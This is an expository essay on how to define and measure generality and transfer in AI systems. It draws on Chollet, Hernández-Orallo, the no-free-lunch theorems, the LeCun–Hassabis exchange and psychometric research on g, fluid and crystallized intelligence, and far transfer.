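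Chollet suggests testing a game-playing AI on games related to the one it already plays. An independent arbiter would design these games to play differently from the original, hide them from the developers, and measure how much experience the AI needs to reach a set level of skill in each. For instance, an AI trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. A weaker version of the test would give OpenAI Five, which knew 16 characters, a set of new ones. Chollet points out that a strong human player can play at a high level with a new character on the first try.

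### From tasks to abilities

A test of hidden tasks scores a system on those tasks, but the test's users want to know how the system will do on others. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València who helped create Animal-AI, has therefore argued that researchers should measure abilities. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the tasks its makers designed it for, while ability-oriented evaluation measures what it can do or learn to do. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car. Hernández-Orallo considers task-oriented evaluation right for specialized systems, but not for assistants or household robots, whose users will give them work that nobody listed in advance.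 He accordingly proposes defining AI as the making of machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

Intelligence tests can be poor measures of machine ability. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of less than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It recognized the type of question and applied a method that Sanghi and Dowe had written for that type, and they stressed that it was not intelligent. Later the psychologist Douglas Detterman, unaware of the program, challenged the makers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson to have it take a specially made battery of tests. The programmers could see the types of test beforehand at the easier level of the challenge, but not at the harder one. Detterman would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed the harder level, which is close to Chollet's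 later demand for developer-aware generalization. Hernández-Orallo doubted that even this would settle the matter, because the examiners could keep replacing whatever tests machines learned to pass.

Measuring abilities also requires a list of them. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo lists fourteen, including navigation, planning and modelling other minds. He and a colleague drew them from research on humans, animals and AI, and treated two abilities as distinct if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. He begins his case for abilities by noting that predictions based on single tasks have a poor record. For example, computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to match them at Go, using completely different methods.

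*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues that if a system has the abilities a medical assistant needs, such as clinical reasoning and effective communication, evaluators could predict how it will handle medical tasks they did not foresee. A long record of test results supports such predictions for people, but it may not support them for machines. Hernández-Orallo warns that a human ability may combine traits that merely happen to occur together in our species. An ability score for a machine is therefore a forecast of transfer that evaluators still have to check on new tasks.

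### Generality and capability

We can describe how general a system is by comparing the difficulty of the tasks it solves and fails, without dividing tasks into domains. By this measure, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, while a less general one solves some hard tasks but fails easier ones. A system that solves all easy tasks and no hard ones is therefore very general but not very capable.

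Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, its expected difficulty $\mathbb{H}$ is the average difficulty of its successes, and its spread $S$ shows how far those successes scatter from the ideal of solving everything up to one point and nothing after it:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \mathbb{H} = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2\mathbb{H} - \Psi)}$$

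Generality is $1/S$. Three systems with the same capability, on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, show what it adds:

| The system solves | Capability | Expected difficulty | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No task up to 5, every task above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A simple average over the tasks would give these systems the same score if the test had an equal number of tasks at each level. On puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most people, because they solved hard series based on such progressions and failed easy series built on other patterns.

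The measure requires a scale of difficulty that suits both people and machines, which is hard to find for tasks as different as cooking and chess. It also doesn't account for novelty. A system could reach infinite generality on tasks its developers had solved for it one by one, so measuring transfer would still require hidden tasks.

### Novelty runs out

Critics can object that a domain stops being unseen as soon as someone uses it in a test. For example, according to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), the test games from each round of General Video Game AI became practice games for the next, so the organizers had to keep writing new ones. The Animal-AI tests are now public too.

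This makes transfer harder to measure, but the idea is still coherent. The set $K$ of known domains belongs to a particular system at a particular date. If a system succeeds on its first encounter with a domain outside its $K$, publishing that domain later does not change that result. But the test loses its usefulness for later systems, so scores on the same test from different years may measure different things. A rise between them may come from better transfer or from better preparation.

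In practice, the supply of new tasks limits this kind of measurement. People can write only so many, and if a program generates them, developers can work out its rules. Chollet suggests a "teacher" program that keeps learning and draws new material from the real world, so that its tasks do not all follow one fixed set of rules.

### What is new to a model that has read the internet?

A harder problem is that nobody can certify what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. As described in the previous section, filters missed reworded test problems, and the answers to a private genomics test were in published case reports. Keeping a test secret guarantees that its exact questions are new, but not that the task is, let alone the domain. Nearly every human pursuit, including cookery and organic chemistry, has been written about online, so almost every existing domain is already in $K$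 for such a model.

The condition on developers is just as hard to meet. A company's thousands of employees have together encountered most domains, so a strict reading of the definition would leave only domains that did not exist when the system was built. Evaluators could loosen the condition by considering only what reached the system through its training data, its code or the software used with it during the test. Checking this requires records that an outside evaluator often cannot inspect.

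Invented domains, with made-up rules and objects, are the best available test of success in unseen domains, since nobody can have written about them. They still overlap with familiar ones; a made-up card game, for example, still has turns, hands and opponents. Chollet's measure of priors handles this overlap better than a yes-or-no test of novelty because it reduces credit in proportion to what the system already had. Uncertainty about exposure matters less for failures than for successes. A model that solves a puzzle may have met something similar in training, but possible exposure makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

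### First try or fast learning

Even when a domain is certified as new, "success" in it could mean doing well at once or learning quickly, and these two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose system C scores 0.40 in a new domain with no practice and gains 0.02 with each hour of practice, while system D starts at 0.10 and gains 0.08 an hour. C leads for the first five hours, but after ten hours D leads by 0.90 to 0.60.

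If evaluators set a level of skill and count the hours needed to reach it, as Chollet proposes, the winner still depends on the level they choose, just as it depended on the choice of $n$. C reaches a score of 0.30 immediately and D needs two and a half hours, but for a score of 0.80, C needs 20 hours and D fewer than nine. Publishing the whole learning curve would let readers choose the level themselves.

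The Animal-AI contest tested agents on their first attempt, while the 2017 learning track gave them five minutes of practice. Chollet's formula gives more credit for learning, since a system that does well at once in a new domain probably owes much of its success to priors. But a user may reasonably care more about the first attempt. Chollet mentions that practice can be dangerous, and when it is, an evaluator might want to count the risk a learner takes as well as the information it uses. D's early mistakes do little harm in a video game, but a hospital choosing a system to handle an unfamiliar emergency would want C.

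## Can any mind transfer to every domain, and do humans?

A transfer score is an average over new domains that somebody has to choose. If the average covers every conceivable domain with equal weight, which may seem the fairest choice, every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorems prove this, and they get their name because a learner that does well on some problems must do badly on the rest.

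### A small proof

Suppose a box has two switches and a lamp. The switches have four settings, and the lamp is either on or off in each. A learner sees the lamp in two settings and has to predict it in the other two. If every possible wiring of the box is equally likely, the lamp has four equally likely patterns in the two unseen settings. The table shows how many correct predictions two different guesses would get.

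| Actual pattern in the unseen settings | Guess "on, on" | Guess "on, off" |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2 | 1 |
| on, off | 1 | 2 |
| off, on | 1 | 0 |
| off, off | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both guesses average one out of two, and so do the other two possible guesses. The argument works for any number of unseen cases. Pick one of them, and pair each possible pattern with the pattern that differs from it only in that case. The learner has seen the same evidence under both patterns, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. If there are $m$ unseen cases, the prediction $h(x)$ for any case $x$ therefore matches the truth $f(x)$ in exactly half of the $2^m$ patterns:

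$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{f}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x)=f(x)\big] = \frac{2^{m-1}}{2^m} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner reached its prediction. From this, Wolpert (1996) concluded in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation over all possible problems. Researchers often use cross-validation to choose between learning methods, testing each on data hidden from it and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors.

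In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied search algorithms, which look for the best option by trying one after another. They proved that, averaged over all possible problems, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill or one that picks at random. They concluded that results on a few sample problems are little help in predicting performance on other problems. This is a reason for caution when inferring generality from scores on a set of tasks.

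### Why our world is easier

Most boxes that people wire follow a short rule, such as "on when both switches are up", so a learner that expects short rules will beat a coin toss on them. The same expectation makes it do worse than chance on wirings that hardly anyone would make.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) gives the exact condition for the tie in search problems. If the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms tie only if the set contains every rearrangement of every problem in it. For example, a set of landscapes that includes a real hill must also include every map made by shuffling that hill's heights. A set of real landscapes would not contain all these maps, because neighbouring points on real terrain have similar heights. Igel and Toussaint report that sets meeting the condition are a negligible share of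 all possible sets, and that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one.

The reply from Kolmogorov complexity is that the real problems have compressible data in common. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and this length sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Almost all possible data are incompressible. At most one string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody can learn anything.

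Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, showed that real datasets differ from random ones by using trained neural networks to compress their labels. Even counting the size of the network, most of the compressed files were far smaller than random labels would allow. The researchers also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave these to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although the images had no spatial structure. Language models were also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained networks favoured simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner with a bias toward simplicity can serve many unrelated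 domains.

Wolpert had already objected to an earlier argument of this kind. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he writes that he never meant to recommend weighting all problems equally, and that pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use in it. An algorithm does well when it fits the actual distribution of problems, and a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about that distribution. Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for the assumption, but it comes from datasets that people thought worth collecting, so it supports transfer across the kinds of problem people care about, not transfer to every domain.

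Chollet distinguishes generality from universality. A universal system would succeed at every conceivable task, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out if all tasks count equally. A general system succeeds across a wide but limited range of tasks, and he calls human intelligence general only in this sense.

### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose authors include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, rejects calling people general even in the limited sense. It considers two reasons for doing so. One, close to breadth, is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and understanding what they see. The other, close to transfer, is that people can specialize in whatever they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper considers both reasons circular, because they define generality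 by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it.

The main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet a program that beats him is now easy to write. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people. Some animals also have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation. On this account, evolution made humans very good at adapting within the range of tasks that mattered for survival, and they seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive the tasks outside that range.

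Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025, after LeCun had dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can run any program. They could therefore in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

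LeCun and his co-authors answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true. For example, a rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs can take $2^{60}$ bits to write down, about 144 petabytes. Most such rules have no appreciably shorter description, so nobody could learn them.

Neither of these theoretical arguments helps much with the question, though. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's argument would make its hardware as general as a brain. Under realistic limits, every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so the reply would make a person as specialized as Deep Blue and erase the difference that "general" was meant to mark.

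The chess example is more useful, but losing to a machine shows a limit on how well humans play chess, while generality concerns how many kinds of task a system can take on. Chess is even some evidence for Hassabis, because evolution did not prepare anyone for it and a beginner can still learn the rules in an afternoon. LeCun could say that chess draws on evolved abilities, such as planning and guessing what an opponent will do. But then the range of tasks we evolved to handle has to include chess, calculus and aircraft design, and a specialist with that range is hard to tell from a limited generalist.

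The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to in their public exchange. LeCun says in the interview that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and he introduces his objection to the term AGI as "a question of vocabulary".

### Adapting instead of knowing

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. It is measured by how fast it acquires new skills. The paper notes that this is close to Chollet's definition, but drops the word "general" and the comparison with human performance.

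This is a form of transfer with practice, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. If every conceivable task counted equally, no system would adapt faster than another on average. Limiting the tasks to "useful" ones avoids this, but the paper doesn't define "useful".

The paper also argues that specialists will outperform generalists, because a system that spreads finite energy over more tasks has less for each. On this view, one AI is unlikely to fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialists would. This holds if the tasks compete for the same resources. If they share structure, learning one also helps with the others, as in the argument from compression. The paper acknowledges both effects, and the theorems cannot determine which is larger for a given pair of tasks.

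### One mechanism or many

A mind could handle a wide range of tasks without a single general ability. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, explores this in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He observes that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program would do, and suggests that high performance across many domains might be very hard to build. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict random programs, so the example does not count against humans in particular.

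Armstrong also gives a toy model. Suppose a mind has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is their product. This rule favours balanced minds, but minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so if all three take the same effort to build, the specialist is the best use of that effort. Joining two specialists in one brain might help, but only if they work well together. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combine into (21, 21, 5), the result has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. A perfect combination, (100, 100, 5), would have a power of 50,000. Armstrong offers no evidence that the three minds would take equal effort, and still believes that general intelligence is possible. The model shows only that generality depends on how easily specialists can share their results.

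Another essay, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, compares two designs. In a compact intelligence, one efficient method handles every real-world domain, so an improvement in one domain carries over to the others. In an ensemble, many narrow methods work together, and the system has to learn each new domain separately. The essay places humans closer to the ensemble. Damage to one region of the brain can leave people able to recognize objects but not faces, and a rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies are about as good at telling monkey faces apart as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, so at least some of the specialization comes from experience.

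A commenter suggested a third design, a mind that makes new specialists when it needs them, and the essay's author replied that the ensemble was meant to work this way. A fixed set of specialists has breadth without transfer, like DENDRAL's chemical families, but a mind that makes specialists can transfer if it gets practice. Improving the part that makes them would speed up learning everywhere, while improving one specialist would help mostly in its own domain. This fits the evidence that training seldom transfers far in people, and the everyday experience of being bad at something new and then getting better. That experience also means that a test of human transfer without practice would miss most of what people can do.

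### What people get from culture

Humans' ability to handle new domains depends partly on knowledge held outside the individual brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that groups accumulate over generations, and much less to the problem-solving of single minds. He cites the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo, which the local Yandruwandha people prepared in a way that made it safe. Burke and Wills did not follow the full procedure, and both died. They were intelligent adults with an urgent reason to learn, but in an unfamiliar domain they could not work out in time what the Yandruwandha already knew.

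The United States reached the Moon partly by recruiting German engineers who had already spent years building rockets, and those engineers relied on centuries of physics. The Moon landing is therefore a less extreme case of transfer than it looks, even though evolution never prepared anyone for space. Most human learning is like that of a rocketry student, who enters a domain that is new to her but not to her teachers. If Chollet's formula counted everything she takes from teachers and books as experience, her efficiency would be much lower than if it counted only her hours of study.

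Culture cannot be the whole explanation. A dog that grows up in a chemist's house learns no chemistry, so the learner must contribute something too, and someone had to make each advance first, however small. Still, Henrich's argument makes it harder to say whether the general intelligence is a single person or humanity as a whole. Humanity has entered many domains that no human had met before, usually over generations, while a single person learns many domains quickly, but mostly ones that others have already explored.

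### Stating the scope

Both notions of generality therefore need a stated scope. For breadth, the test suite provides one, but people who call a system general usually mean more than the tasks in the suite, so they need to say what larger range those tasks represent. For transfer, the scope has to describe tasks without naming them, as in "board games that an adult can learn in an hour". Developers can know that description without having seen the games.

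It is legitimate to use human abilities to set the range of domains for judging generality, but humans are then general by definition, which is not a discovery. People are general across the occupations and sciences they have developed, although each person masters only a few, but nothing of finite size, including a person, is general across everything computable. A claim of generality over either range should also state what help the learner gets, because a person with a teacher and a library can master far more occupations and sciences in a lifetime than they could alone.

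## Does the split between fluid and crystallized intelligence set a precedent?

How well a person does in an unfamiliar field depends partly on ability and partly on what they have learned from teachers, books and earlier experience. Since the 1940s psychologists have tried to measure these separately, as fluid and crystallized intelligence. The distinction resembles that between transfer and breadth, and decades of test results show when a score for one kind of intelligence can substitute for a score for the other.

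### One factor behind unlike tests

The English psychologist Charles Spearman asked in *General Intelligence* (1904) whether children who do well at one kind of mental work also do well at others. He compared the exam results of 22 boys at a preparatory school with their musical ability and with how small a difference in pitch they could hear. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

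| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between mathematics and music, and the values mostly fall from left to right and from top to bottom. A single common factor would produce this pattern. Suppose that test $i$ correlates with the factor at $\lambda_i$ and has nothing else in common with the other tests. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings:

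$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, would correlate at 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. Psychologists call the common factor *g*.

Spearman checked the idea by comparing groups of activities. He divided the average correlation between two groups by the geometric mean of the correlations within them, which should give 1 if a single factor explains everything. Over twelve comparisons the average was 1.00. The rule failed for activities that closely resembled each other. For two Latin exercises and two French ones he got

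$$\frac{0.59}{\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.71}} = 0.86,$$

so each language involved something of its own besides *g*. Spearman still concluded that whenever two mental activities are at all dissimilar, they correlate only because both draw on the same function.

He admitted that the claim needed far more evidence than he had provided. The correlations themselves have held up well. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes *g* as a universal finding across batteries of mental tests, but says the cause of the correlations is still a mystery.

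### Cattell's two abilities

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell argued that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, quotes his definitions. Fluid ability is a general ability to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old". Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement that a person established in some field long ago. Fluid ability produced these habits, but the person can now use them without fresh insight.

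Much of the idea came from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had tested patients after brain surgery. Hebb thought a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of doing something but not to keep doing it that way. Cattell acknowledged in print that Hebb had independently stated two thirds of the theory. Brown reads their letters as showing that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them.

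Cattell developed the theory further in 1963, and in 1966 he and John Horn tested it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. The most widely accepted model today is based on this work and John Carroll's. It has about 60 narrow abilities at the bottom, about ten broad ones in the middle, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, and *g* at the top.

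The standard fluid test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of abstract shapes. In another kind, they continue a series of numbers. Crystallized tests cover word meanings or general knowledge. In one Swedish vocabulary test, people find the two opposites among five words such as "beautiful, old, sad, fast, young". Anyone who knows the words can answer at once, so the test mostly measures what people have learned.

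### Evidence that the two differ

Cattell said that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines, so adults do their best work with crystallized abilities. Later results broadly agree. Average scores on matrix tests tend to peak in early adulthood, while vocabulary usually holds steady or grows well into middle age and often beyond.

Fluid and crystallized scores have also risen at different rates across generations. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 0.41 IQ points a year on fluid tests and 0.21 on crystallized ones, or roughly 12 and 6 points over 30 years.

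At 0.41 points a year, these gains would leave people born 50 years apart about 20 points apart on a fluid test even if nobody's ability changed with age. Comparing 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds on the same day therefore exaggerates how much fluid ability declines with age. Studies that retest the same people over decades also find a decline, but it starts later.

The gains in fluid scores are also too fast for genetic change to explain, so the scores must depend on environmental factors such as schooling, health or familiarity with abstract puzzles. Fluid tests reduce the influence of learning but don't remove it.

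Hebb separated the two abilities because of what he saw in patients with brain damage. According to Brown, one of Hebb's patients was a 30-year-old man who had undergone surgery on his right temporal lobe eight years earlier. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests and below the mean on tests such as mazes and block designs. Hebb noted that the man's manner and his high score on the Stanford-Binet, a widely used intelligence test, could easily have led an examiner to think his intelligence was unimpaired. But one patient is weak evidence for the theory. The tests he did badly on used shapes and spatial layouts, so the surgery may have damaged his spatial ability and left his reasoning about new problems intact.

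### What knowledge reveals about ability

Cattell proposed investment theory to explain how fluid and crystallized intelligence are related. In this theory, a child starts with one general ability to perceive relations and uses it to learn to read, calculate and reason. Motivation and good teaching matter too, but a child who grasps relations quickly tends to learn more in every subject. Knowledge in different subjects becomes correlated because the same ability helped produce all of it.

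The theory predicts that among people with similar opportunities to learn, differences in knowledge mostly reflect differences in fluid ability, so fluid ability and *g* should be almost identical. In a population with unequal opportunities, knowledge also reflects those opportunities, so fluid ability and *g* should differ more.

Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, measured the correlation between fluid ability and *g* in 3,570 people who had taken tests at Swedish employment offices when applying for vocational training. The 17 tests included matrices, number series, reading in Swedish and a vocabulary test using opposites. The correlation was close to 1 within each of three groups: people who had been to school in Sweden, immigrants schooled in Europe or other Western countries, and immigrants schooled elsewhere. It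 fell to 0.83 when they analysed all three groups together.

The pattern fits investment theory well. An immigrant who has spent eight years in Sweden, the study's average, may know fewer Swedish words than a Swede with the same fluid ability. Among Swedes, the same vocabulary gap would be better evidence of a difference in ability.

Nobody in the study took all 17 tests, so the researchers had to estimate the relations from incomplete data. They also tested each person at only one point in time, so they could not observe fluid ability turning into knowledge. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) describe the direct evidence for the theory as limited. They write that perhaps the most thorough test is a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle, who concluded that people do not seem to invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities. The weaker claim, that knowledge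 is a fair guide to ability only among people with similar chances to learn, doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

### Why a broad test works on people

Positive correlations also explain why a long list of familiar kinds of task can be a good test of how people will do on other kinds. Suppose two batteries have $n$ tests each, and every test correlates with every other at $\rho$. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at

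$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If every pair of tests correlates at $\rho = 0.3$, two batteries of two tests each correlate at only 0.46, but two batteries of 20 tests each correlate at 0.90, even though they share no tests. In a larger battery, the skills specific to each test average out, so the total score mostly reflects what the tests have in common.

In 2004 Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues compared three large batteries taken by the same people and found that the *g* factors from the three correlated perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. Nearly all the correlations between *g* factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar sets of matrix problems. Cattell had designed his culture-fair tests to measure intelligence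 without the influence of schooling, but this one agreed less well with the other batteries because its scores depend too much on skill specific to one kind of puzzle.

Short tests have the same problem. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* reports a correlation of only 0.76 between a ten-part IQ score and a two-part score from the same test. A battery's content also matters. According to *Commenting on the "Great Debate"*, a general factor from the ASVAB, the aptitude battery of the American armed forces, may differ greatly from one based on reasoning tests, because the ASVAB relies heavily on knowledge. Horn came to reject *g* because he saw it as a mixture of abilities that changed with the choice of tests. The near-perfect correlations between large, varied batteries are a good answer to his objection, but that answer does not apply to narrow batteries.

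A vocabulary test alone is a good measure of *g* in people. Sarraf and colleagues point out that vocabulary and similar knowledge tests often correlate with *g* more strongly than individual reasoning tests do, although defining a word takes little effort. Part of this may be due to the makeup of the test batteries, since several verbal tests in one battery raise each other's correlations with the total score. Investment theory offers another explanation. People work out the meanings of most words from context, so a large vocabulary results from many successful inferences.

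For people, then, breadth is a reasonable substitute for a test of transfer. The correlations in these studies, however, only reflect how people rank against each other. A high total on one test battery suggests that a person will do better than others on an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't show that anyone will do well on it.

### Training one skill rarely helps distant ones

If one general ability lies behind many skills, practising one demanding skill might improve the others. Psychologists have tested this for over a century. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed in 1901 that training carries over only to the extent that two tasks share elements. Researchers now distinguish near transfer, to closely related domains, from far transfer, to loosely related ones. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying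 algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

Transfer distance has several dimensions. In a 2002 taxonomy, Barnett and Ceci separated what a person learns from the context in which they use it. The context of use can differ from the context of learning in field of knowledge, physical place, time, purpose, social setting and mode, such as writing or speech. A student who learns about controlled experiments in a physics class and uses the idea at home ten years later to compare two fertilizers has transferred it across most of these dimensions.

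*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and exergames (games that involve physical exercise), with data from 21,968 participants. The table gives the average gain over a control group, in standard deviations.

| | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
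|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tests | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, from all the programmes to distant skills | 0.12 | 0.00 |

People who expect a benefit often try harder on the second test, so an active control group does some other activity that leads its members to expect improvement too. The uncorrected far-transfer gain is less than two IQ points, and it disappears once the researchers correct for expectations and unpublished negative results.

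Some researchers dispute averaging these programmes together. Gobet and Sala discuss an article in which 48 researchers in the field assume that each kind of training will have its own pattern of effects. Gobet and Sala reply that the far-transfer results vary no more between programmes than chance would produce. This reply is strong for working memory, which has 70 samples in the corrected analysis, but weak for chess, which has only three.

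The newest results leave a little more room for far transfer. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, compared "span" training, in which people recall a list after a short delay, with "updating" training, in which they continually replace the items they are holding in mind. Span training improved scores outside memory by only 0.008 standard deviations, and updating training improved them by 0.12. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fu and colleagues required a control group but not an active one, so expectations may account for some of the gain. The 0.12 is also the same small figure that Sala and colleagues got before their corrections. The typical programme in the new analysis lasted seven hours, so we can infer little from it about the effects of years of schooling.

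These findings can seem to contradict the idea that people are general, but they concern a different quantity. In the notation of the transfer formula, where $n$ is the amount of practice in a new domain $d$, training studies estimate

$$s(d \mid n,\ \text{trained in } A) - s(d \mid n),$$

which is the head start that training in some other domain $A$ provides. Transfer as a measure of generality is $s(d \mid n)$ itself. A chess player may learn algebra quickly even though chess gave her no advantage. Sala and colleagues similarly suggest that people who excel in several fields do so because they learn faster in general, and not because skill in one field carried over to the next. Human generality appears to lie mostly in the ability to learn, and a few hours of training hardly change that ability.

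### Index or cause

Correlations among test scores do not require *g* to be something real that people have in different amounts, as Spearman treated it. In the mutualism model, which Sarraf and colleagues describe, separate mental processes strengthen one another as a child develops. For instance, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading exercises reasoning. Scores become correlated as a result, and *g* summarizes the correlations without causing them.

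Kovacs and Conway reach a similar view with a different argument in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). They argue that each test draws on several processes, some specific to words or shapes and some general, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind. Many tests use the general processes, so a weakness in any of them limits performance on all those tests. If someone has a 0.9 chance of knowing the words in a problem but only a 0.5 chance of keeping its parts in mind, the chance of solving it is 0.45, and a better vocabulary can raise it only to 0.5. Reasoning about new problems depends most on the general processes, which would explain why fluid ability is so closely related to *g*.

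Which account is right hardly matters for predictions about people, because the correlations exist either way and the next person to take a test will probably have much the same mental processes as the last. It matters a great deal for a machine, which may have no process that takes part in most of its tasks. In a router that sends each task to a separate specialist, the only such process is the routing itself, so we can infer very little about that system from the human correlations.

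The *g* factor also describes differences between people, not the range of any one person's abilities. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no *g*, but each person could still learn chess, cookery and chemistry. Finding a *g* factor among AI systems would therefore not show that any of them is general, though it would help predict scores on new benchmarks from scores on old ones.

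### How much carries over to machines

The human evidence is a good reason to report breadth and transfer separately. Fluid and crystallized scores change differently over a lifetime and have risen at different rates between generations, and a single total would hide both differences. The separation matters even more for machines, because developers can add knowledge to a system directly. Breadth and transfer correspond only roughly to crystallized and fluid intelligence, since a broad battery usually includes matrix puzzles as well as vocabulary, so its total mixes both abilities.

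Measuring breadth in place of transfer is much harder to justify for machines. It works for people because they learn in roughly similar ways from roughly similar amounts of experience. Even the difference between growing up in Sweden and arriving there as an adult weakened the link between knowledge and fluid ability. A language model trained on much of the internet differs from any person far more than that. Its vocabulary is some evidence of how much text it trained on, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it learns. The same caution applies to definitions of AGI that borrow their list of broad abilities from human psychology.

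Fluid tests do not solve the problem on their own, because people and machines can practise them. Cattell listed familiarity with tests as an influence on scores separate from general ability. A person who has studied hundreds of matrix problems is partly using crystallized skill on the next one. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program relied entirely on ready-made methods. A machine may have trained on millions of such problems, while most people have practised only a few.

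## What do the ARC grid puzzles show about transfer?

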